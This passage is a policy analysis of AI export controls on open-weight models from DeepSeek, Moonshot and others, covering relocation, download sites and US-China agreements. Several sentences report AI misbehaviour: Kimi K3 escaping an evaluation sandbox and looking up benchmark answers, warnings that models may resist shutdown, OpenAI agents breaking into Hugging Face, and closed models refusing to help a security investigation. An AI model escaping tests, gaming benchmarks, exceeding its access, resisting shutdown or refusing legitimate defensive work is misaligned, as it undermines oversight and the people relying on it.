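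Because DeepSeek compares each model with its rivals, its thresholds will rise as other developers improve. A model that reaches L3 today could drop to L2 within months if American companies launch better closed models. The policy is therefore more likely to delay releases than to end them. Few models should reach L3 while open models trail the closed frontier in hacking by six or seven months, the gap Epoch AI estimated in October. One less cautious laboratory could also undo much of the restraint at L2 by publishing a stronger model, which would make everyone else's models look less risky by comparison.

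### Did the draft cause these changes?

The draft would ban exports of some AI that writes malicious code and restrict AI that finds software flaws. A week later, Moonshot announced cuts to skills closely related to those the draft covers. Developers would have good reason to keep their models outside the ban, because the automatic licence does not apply to prohibited technology.

Moonshot could not have filtered the data, trained K3.1 Pro and tested it within that week. But it may have known about the revision in advance. The ministries began preparing it in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). Two lawyers quoted there said officials had adjusted some AI entries since an earlier version. Advance knowledge might also explain Z.ai's review in August. So 16 October is a poor dividing line between developers'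 behaviour before and after the government's plans.

The draft is a weaker explanation for the details of the releases. MOFCOM proposes to leave API access outside the rules, so a developer worried only about export licensing could offer the full model through its API and weaken only the weights it publishes. But Moonshot seems to have put the weakened model in its own apps and API too, and Alibaba reduced the hacking skills of a model whose weights it was not publishing. Alibaba also has little reason under the draft to withhold those weights, since publishing them requires no licence until the new Catalogue takes effect and would probably qualify for an automatic licence afterwards.

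DeepSeek called its policy a precaution in the absence of settled regulation, according to Delo.ua's *DeepSeek ограничит доступ к своим самым мощным моделям ИИ из-за риска кибератак*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal. A Chinese company might not mention official pressure even if it existed, so the policy's content is better evidence of its motive. DeepSeek's levels depend on how dangerous a model's abilities are compared with those of other models. The draft's main entry for large models instead depends on size, training compute and general rank, so a company preparing for that entry would have written a different policy.

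Safety worries explain more of the release record. In August Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute and looked up a benchmark's answers online. In September a Chinese standards committee warned that the most powerful models might get around their safeguards and resist being shut down, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. In November Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said models would be good enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do real harm.

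One reason for scepticism is that Chinese developers had shown little public interest in safety testing. Actualno cites an October count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only about 31 (3.6%) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Government pressure could explain the sudden change, and so could the models themselves, if K3's jump from 33.3% to 90.5% in one update (before the cuts) is typical.

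The companies may also have wanted to discourage further US measures against them. The White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and in October the Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek as a supplier to federal civilian agencies. Removing hacking skills from their models would take little effort and make further measures harder to justify.

Growing concern about models' improving ability to hack seems the most likely cause of the cuts, with some encouragement from the government. The published text of the draft probably added little. MOFCOM also cited the danger of cyberattacks, so officials and developers may have been reacting to the same improvement, and safety and the draft were probably not entirely separate causes.

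### Revenue, chips and distillation

Alibaba's decision is easiest to explain by revenue. Webster wrote in Transpacifica that business reasons were apparently behind its earlier closed model too. Moonshot is seeking revenue while still publishing its models. Very large operators need a separate agreement to run K3.1 Pro, and CafeF cites a report that puts the threshold at $20 million in annual revenue. DeepSeek, by contrast, seems unlikely to be planning to close its models for profit, since Brand and Lambert expect other companies to adopt DeepInfer quickly and offer DeepSeek's models more cheaply.

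A shortage of computing power could delay a model or keep it small, but it is a poor explanation for withholding finished weights. A developer that can't serve all its customers gains if other companies run the model on their own chips. In April DeepSeek said a lack of computing power had severely limited its V4 Pro service, according to Investor.bg's *DeepSeek представя флагманския си AI модел една година след първоначалния пробив*, yet it published the weights.

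The shortage shows some signs of easing. The April version of DeepSeek's Flash model had 284 billion parameters, about half as many as the October version, according to Mint's *DeepSeek is back*. Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) reports that by December DeepSeek was serving large numbers of V4.1 Flash users on Huawei chips and had published the code for doing so. One analyst quoted there expected this to free more advanced chips for training.

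The US chip rule came too late to explain what Chinese developers released from October to December. The Commerce Department announced it on 16 November, after the Moonshot and Tencent launches and one day before Bloomberg reported on Alibaba. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies with pending sales have 90 days to obtain the new licences. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Any effect on Chinese training runs should appear in models launched later that year.

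American companies began trying to block distillation much earlier. OpenAI cut off API access from China in July 2024, and Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies outside China in September 2025. *China's AI upstart DeepSeek drops new model* (Liu, 2026) reports that by April 2026 both had accused DeepSeek of distilling their models. Tighter blocking could slow Chinese developers down, but it should make their models worse at most things. Moonshot deliberately lowered its model's hacking score and still reported 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%.

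Moonshot reported those programming scores itself. In an independent SemiAnalysis test of professional tasks, published on 2 November, Opus 5.5 completed 12%, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 5.4% and GLM-5.3 2.7%. A gap of that size is consistent with blocking having had some effect, but it can't explain why a developer would remove one skill or keep its weights private.

### Releases that would separate the explanations

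Seven weeks is too short to show that the draft had no effect on openness, even though DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot all made open releases in that time. If the draft had given each developer an independent one-in-three chance of closing its release, all three would still have released openly 30% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). No one has yet needed an automatic licence, so these releases show only how developers behave while they expect one.

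Hy4 is the earliest test. If Tencent publishes the weights within a few weeks of the launch, engineering or final checks would explain the delay. If it is selling access to the model but still hasn't published the weights by the spring, revenue and official pressure both become more likely explanations.

Model sizes could be clearer evidence of the draft's influence than decisions to keep weights closed. Several new models with about 1.9 trillion parameters would be hard to explain without the draft's limit of 2 trillion. Cuts to the hacking ability of small models ranked far below any top ten would suggest a concern with safety, because most of those models would fall outside the draft even without the cuts.

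How a published model differs from the one its developer hosts will also matter. If the published version lacks only hacking skills, the likely reason is security, whether the company or the government insisted on it. If it is worse at everything, the company is probably protecting its sales. A weaker or late hosted model would suggest trouble with chips or distillation, since trouble with either makes the model harder to train.

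The most informative case would be a flagship model of more than 2 trillion parameters that Moonshot or DeepSeek finishes soon after the new Catalogue takes effect. If both companies sell access to such a model but withhold its weights for months, while developers outside China keep publishing comparable weights, the licence would be the likely cause. DeepSeek's own policy could cause the same delay, but only for a model that had caught up with its rivals in one of the four dangerous areas. A long delay for a model clearly behind in all four would suggest that MOFCOM was responsible.

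## Would controls stop open releases or move them to other countries?

Open releases could move abroad in two ways. In relocation, a laboratory leaves a country that restricts open weights and publishes from another. In substitution, the laboratory stays but stops publishing open weights, and developers in other countries become the leading publishers. A government can obstruct relocation because it has power over the people, companies and data centres on its territory, but it has much less power over the foreign developers who publish in substitution.

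Earlier disputes offer little guidance on whether controls would lead developers to relocate. OpenBSD's founder was already working in Canada, and the RISC-V association changed where it was registered without moving its engineers.

### What a laboratory would have to take with it

To continue training frontier models in another country, a laboratory would need its staff, its unpublished weights and code, a supply of chips, and a company that could own the technology there. Different laws apply to each:

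| What has to move | An American laboratory going to Canada | A Chinese laboratory going to Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Free to emigrate, though unpublished technology they take with them is still subject to the EAR | Officials can stop individuals from leaving the country |
| Unpublished weights and code | Probably no licence needed, unless BIS sends a letter | Registration now if the technology is in MOFCOM's draft, and a licence or a ban once the new Catalogue takes effect |
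| Published weights | No permission needed | No permission needed |
| Computing power | Available in Canada | Available abroad, but US rules restrict large rentals to companies headquartered in China |
| Ownership | A committee chaired by the Treasury can block a foreign buyer | Registration, and possibly a review of the investment |

If the United States required licences for open releases, an American start-up could not avoid the requirement by uploading a finished model from Toronto. Unpublished technology of American origin stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes, so the upload would need the same licence as one from Texas.

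The start-up would do better to train its next model in Canada. In November 2026 BIS removed the provision that covered weights trained abroad on American chips. A model that a Canadian company trained from scratch in Canada would therefore probably be outside American control, if the company did not rely on American technology that BIS had restricted. But a government determined to control open weights could restore the provision, and Congress could revive the ENFORCE Act's idea of requiring licences for Americans who work on such models abroad. Moving to a new cluster would also take months, so it would not help the start-up release a model that was nearly ready to publish.

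The larger American publishers have even less reason to leave. Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI make their money from other products, and leaving would put those businesses at risk for the sake of models they give away.

A Chinese laboratory might want to leave China to get better chips. A commentary promoted by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, claimed in August 2026 that Chinese developers depend on smuggled American-designed chips and on data centres overseas. If a laboratory moved its headquarters to Singapore, and US officials accepted that the move was genuine, it might be able to rent more computing power. MOFCOM's draft would give companies a reason to stay Chinese, since it offers automatic licences to those that build and run their own data centres abroad. Those companies would still need American permission for many of the chips.

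### Manus and the limits of moving to Singapore

Manus, which makes an AI agent for tasks such as research and data analysis, made the best-known attempt to leave China. Its Chinese founders launched the agent in March 2025. In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and dismissed many of its staff in China. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, according to ChinaTalk, and press reports put the price at more than $2 billion.

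In January 2026 MOFCOM announced that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. Officials reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China during the review. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, then led a security review that ended in the spring with the deal's reversal. In July the Chinese authorities were still examining whether Manus had broken export control law in its efforts to leave China, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank.

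ORF Middle East, another think tank, sees the case as a sign that restructuring through Singapore would no longer put a model developed in China beyond Beijing's reach. That seems right for a company whose founders still travel to China. It is less clear for one that had moved all its people and operations out of China years earlier.

Manus is also an imperfect comparison for an open-weight laboratory. It had built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and versions of Qwen, so the dispute was about software, know-how and ownership. Beijing stepped in when an American company was about to acquire all three. If Manus had stayed independent in Singapore, officials might have left it alone. A laboratory that moved there and published its weights for everyone, including Chinese companies, would worry Beijing less than a sale to Meta. But it would have to take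 unpublished training code and checkpoints with it, and both are among the technologies in the new draft.

### Registering a change of control

The interim registration rules that China's Ministry of Commerce published in October now cover part of what happened with Manus. A company must register before a foreign entity becomes the owner or "actual controller" of listed technology inside China. The Indian Express points out that this applies even if no code crosses a border. If Manus's technology was on the list, the sale to Meta would have required registration under these rules even if every Manus engineer and server had stayed in Beijing.

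The wording also seems to cover a founder who transfers a laboratory's patents and weights to a Singapore company that the founder owns, which would change the legal owner but not the actual controller.

ChinaTalk says that this clause codifies the Manus case and that similar deals would need a licence. Until the final Catalogue is in force, Beijing would have to use other powers to stop a sale, such as the investment review it used against Manus or the outbound investment rules that, according to FDD, Beijing introduced in June.

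Lawyers largely agree on the clause's purpose but are unsure exactly what it covers. Greenberg Traurig lists actual control and minority investments among the open questions. An American fund that bought 15% of Moonshot would not ordinarily control it, but might if the agreement let the fund veto major decisions. Many Chinese start-ups already have a parent company in the Cayman Islands, and the announcement does not explain how the clause applies to them. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns that the new rules may affect even technology sharing within a corporate group, so a laboratory could not assume that it may freely send its training code to its own Singapore office.

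None of the listed situations clearly covers an engineer who resigns from DeepSeek and joins Mistral in Paris without taking any files, so this route is still fairly open, although trade secret law and travel restrictions could hinder it. If enough engineers did this, a foreign laboratory would be better placed to replace DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek itself would not have relocated.

### How much a substitute reduces the delay

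If a control stops one developer from publishing, the public has to wait until somebody else publishes a comparable model. Suppose that, without controls, a Chinese laboratory would publish a model of a given ability in March, an American laboratory in July and a French one in November. These dates are invented, but the order of the developers is realistic for late 2026.

A US control alone would not delay public access, because the Chinese model would still come out in March. A Chinese control alone would delay access by four months, to July, and controls in both countries would delay it by eight months, to November. The two controls have a larger effect together because each blocks the substitute for the model the other blocks.

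The example assumes that developers keep to their timetables whatever their competitors do. In practice, a control could also change who has the chips and the motive to publish.

### If only the United States controls open weights

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi could keep releasing open models under US export controls, as could Mistral and the national projects that build on other developers' weights. These companies already publish most of the strongest open models, so the controls would mainly remove weaker American ones.

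Much of the shift to Chinese models has already happened without controls on open releases. ORF Middle East reports that Chinese models' share of the text processed on OpenRouter rose from under 2% in October 2024 to more than 45% in April 2026. Leading American companies were free to publish their best models throughout that period and chose not to. National projects have also switched to Chinese models. Rakuten AI 3.0, which was Japan's largest model when it launched in March 2026 and had some government funding, is built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

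A shortage of chips is the main constraint on the Chinese developers, but it also gives them a motive to publish their models, since other companies can then serve the users. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds that open releases attract investors and talented staff, as DeepSeek's success showed. Tighter American chip controls could therefore weaken Chinese models without causing the companies to keep them private.

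An American export control might help Chinese developers of open models find customers. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that, after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, the former US official Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would come to prefer Chinese open models to American frontier models, at least on the margin. Brookings' *Why Open Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest single potential threat to the country's lead in AI. That seems exaggerated, because the American lead has depended little on open models so far. But it is hard to dispute the narrower point that the control would harm American publishers without removing their Chinese competitors' models.

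The exception would be an American model well ahead of every Chinese one, which would have no substitute for some months.

### If only China does

Two weeks before MOFCOM's draft, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If that happened and the United States did nothing, the most likely suppliers of replacements would be Nvidia, Reflection AI, Meta and OpenAI in the United States and Mistral in France. All of them can get advanced American chips more easily than their Chinese competitors.

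Some developers have commercial reasons to release open models, though they may not want to publish their best work. Nvidia has the most dependable motive, because organisations that run their own models buy chips, an interest that Shivam notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. In March 2026 Nvidia set up the Nemotron Coalition, in which developers including Mistral, Perplexity, India's Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab pool research, data and computing power to build open frontier models. Mistral can sell services to governments and companies that want to avoid dependence on American providers, and open weights help it win their trust.

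Meta and OpenAI are less dependable sources of open models, since both have closed models to sell. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* cites an assessment that a Meta model was, in its current form, "not suitable for open sourcing". Chinese competition may be one reason American companies release open weights at all. If free Chinese models stopped improving, OpenAI would lose fewer customers to them and have less need to offer a free model of its own. But the companies and universities that now use Qwen or Kimi would want a replacement, which would reward whoever published one.

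A narrow Chinese control might end open releases of models like Kimi K3 but still allow models like GLM-5.2, the previous open leader. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, reported in July 2026 that K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about a dozen tests. GLM-5.2 scored 51, and the best closed American model was three points ahead of K3. K3 exceeds the draft's limit of 2 trillion parameters, but GLM-5.2 is below it, as are all the models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Xiaomi that ChinaTalk counted in October.

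If officials had blocked only models above 2 trillion parameters that July, the best open model would have been GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, which scored six points below the actual leader on this index. A rule that also blocked models in the global top ten would probably have covered GLM-5.2.

This comparison excludes Mistral's Large 4 because it was published in November. That month, the business news site PYMNTS described Kimi and Mistral as matching the frontier, which would make Mistral a serious substitute. But the National Law Review had placed Mistral's flagship below the frontier earlier in the year, and a single model generation is limited evidence.

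### If both do

Mistral would then be the obvious leader. Consensus Drift calls it the closest thing to a frontier-class open-weight laboratory outside the United States and China. The paper's index lists six national or regional projects built wholly or partly on Mistral's models, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. But the most recent dates from February 2025, so Mistral had not been gaining such users while Qwen was.

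Most other candidates, such as the makers of Rakuten AI, SEA-LION and K2 Think, start from Chinese weights. They could keep improving the weights already published, but the resulting models would fall further behind the closed frontier each year. To replace those weights, the developers would have to train their own base models.

A wealthy country could afford enough computing power to match the largest Chinese training runs so far. About 6,500 H100 chips could do this in three months, running at 40% of their peak speed. Renting them would cost about $35 million at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour. Failed runs and earlier experiments would add a lot to that cost, and finding experienced researchers would be harder than finding the money.

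Other countries also have a motive to build their own models. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes growing demand from countries for control over how people build, deploy and govern AI within their borders. But a government that pays for a national model may want its own companies to benefit first, which it can achieve without publishing the weights.

Open releases from other countries would still be vulnerable to American control of chips. Washington could make chip sales to France or the Emirates conditional on rules about publishing weights, as the Diffusion Framework's weights provision did for private transfers. Joint projects would also be exposed to American controls. If Mistral built an open model with American members of the Nemotron Coalition, BIS might argue that the model contained American technology.

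Beijing's and Washington's actions so far do not amount to this case. Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* describes Beijing moving to limit the spread of Chinese models abroad just as Washington moves to limit their spread into the United States. Both measures would restrict Chinese models but leave American and European developers free to publish, so the result would resemble the case where only China has a control.

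### Download sites as a point of control

Most people get open weights from a few websites, so controlling those sites might seem easier for a government than controlling dozens of developers. The largest is Hugging Face, an American company. US officials could order it to remove a model or block new ones. Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, which might give officials more influence because Nvidia needs US licences for many of its chip sales.

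Such an order would usually be unnecessary for an American model, since officials could go directly to the developer. It would be more useful against Chinese developers, whom the US government cannot reach. But they could post their weights on Alibaba's ModelScope or their own sites instead. The United States could not shut those sites down, although China could block foreign access to them.

Copies would also spread quickly. At 16 bits per weight, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 5.6 terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about half a day. People can share it without a central site. In 2023 Mistral released a model by posting a link for BitTorrent, a system in which users copy files directly from one another. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter that opposes restrictions, concedes that modified versions of released weights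 are difficult to trace.

Removing a model from Hugging Face would still reduce its use. Many programmers would not bother to find a copy elsewhere, and those who did would need to check that nobody had tampered with it. A developer could make that check easier by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the original files. Removal would hardly slow down a hacking group or an intelligence service.

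Companies that run models for customers are easier to regulate than download sites, because running a large model requires expensive machines and customers need a provider that stays in business. In April 2026 Alibaba announced a partnership with the American company Fireworks AI to host Qwen 3.6 Plus on Western infrastructure, according to ORF Middle East. The American or Chinese government could obstruct such a deal. China could do so by refusing an ordinary licence if the model was restricted and its weights unpublished. Alex Colville, an analyst whom Shivam cites, thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud providers, even for open-weight models.

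In Khawam's terms, hosting services are a chokepoint for ordinary commercial use of a published model. Download sites are a chokepoint only before the files are first uploaded, and only if the developer has nowhere else to post them.

### CNAS on sovereignty

In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), Vivek Chilukuri treats MOFCOM's draft as a problem for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to develop, use and govern AI on its own terms. He writes that the draft signalled a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. Six months earlier, he and Ruby Scanlon had argued that the American AI Exports Program would succeed only if it met other countries' demand for sovereignty. According to Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026), they warned that many of those countries wanted to define sovereignty themselves instead of accepting Washington's definition.

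If both arguments are right, countries that built on Chinese weights have a supplier that may become unreliable, and the United States has a chance to replace it. But a country that has already downloaded Kimi K3 could fairly object that it is more sovereign than one that buys access to a closed American model, because Washington can cut off that access, as the June letter to Anthropic showed. Unless an American offer included weights the customer could keep, it would be weaker on the point Chilukuri and Scanlon emphasise.

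The objection is stronger for a ministry that translates documents than for a national cyber defence agency, which needs models nearly as good as the best that attackers have.

Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) compares China's free weights with the telecoms equipment that the Chinese company Huawei sold abroad. She argues that China gives the weights away to sell the products around them and control the resulting dependency. The comparison is imperfect because users can download the weights and run them without the developer, which they can't do with a Huawei telephone network. It works better for a customer who also uses Alibaba's cloud. In Europe, the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* similarly warns that uncritical adoption of Chinese open weights replaces one dependency with another.

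MOFCOM has since given Sharma's argument some support. In answers to journalists, it promised easier technology exports for cooperation among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that 29 countries founded in July 2026. This preference makes no difference for weights that anyone can download, but if open releases became rarer, membership might help a country obtain models that others could not.

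### Meyers and the enforcement of a ban

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty. The answers depend on whether the ban covers publishing, hosting or use.

A ban on use is the hardest to enforce, while a ban on publishing is the easiest if the developer is within the government's reach. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how an American ban on Chinese models would apply to a company that runs one on its own servers, to a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or to a version of that model that someone later hosts in Europe. Officials would need to decide how much retraining makes a Chinese model American. They would also need a way to recognise the original weights in a modified copy,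 and a user with a private server has no obligation to show them that copy.

A ban can change behaviour without stopping every copy. Large companies employ lawyers, undergo audits and usually obey rules even when they expect few others to. If the United States banned Chinese weights, banks and defence contractors would remove them, and cloud providers would stop offering them. The ban could therefore succeed in reducing Chinese influence over American business, but not in preventing cyberattacks, because attackers would ignore it.

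The ban would also deprive some defenders of tools they use. According to the Atlantic Council, Hugging Face ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, because closed models hosted by other companies had refused to help.

An American ban would not bind Japan or Singapore. But if Washington asked its allies to adopt the same rule, projects like Rakuten's would have to start again on a different base model. Both countries wanted their own models partly so that a foreign government could not make such decisions for them.

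### Could Washington and Beijing close the gap together?

The US and Chinese governments have agreed on very little about open weights so far. In July 2026, both joined the other 19 members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in supporting open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News' *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). Under that wording, each country can decide how much assurance is enough. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) said in October that it favoured dialogue with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control over it.

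A general agreement to restrict open weights is unlikely because China would give up more than the United States. The leading American companies already keep their best models private, so the United States would lose little. Chinese laboratories would lose their main way of reaching foreign users, and the Chinese government would probably want better access to chips in return.

A narrower agreement would be more realistic. Each government could require its own developers to test a model before publishing it, and to delay the release if the model was far more capable than existing open models in hacking or biological weapons. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes a similar proposal for developers in general, basing the degree of openness on a rigorous risk assessment. DeepSeek's release policy already works partly this way, but its standard shifts as competitors improve. Two governments would need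 fixed tests so that one country's releases didn't loosen the rule for the other.

Violations would be easy to detect, because anyone can download and test an open release, but by then they would be impossible to reverse. The governments would therefore want to test models before publication, and their own export rules would make that harder. Testers need a model's weights to find out what it can do without its safeguards, and under MOFCOM's draft a Chinese developer would probably need an ordinary licence to give a restricted model's unpublished weights to American testers. Each government could test its own country's models and share the results, but it would then have to trust the other's testers.

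Developers in other countries would still be free to publish. Companies in the United States and China design nearly all advanced AI chips, so the two governments could make foreign buyers accept the same release rules. In theory, that would close most of the gap, but it would also confirm the fears that made other countries want sovereign AI. France might voluntarily accept a rule limited to exceptionally dangerous models, particularly if it helped write the tests.

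Even then, an agreement would only delay open releases. As training methods improve, reaching a given level of ability takes less computing power, so more developers can afford it each year. The delay could still be longer than either government could achieve alone, and the extra time would matter most when defenders had not yet had time to prepare for a model's hacking skills.
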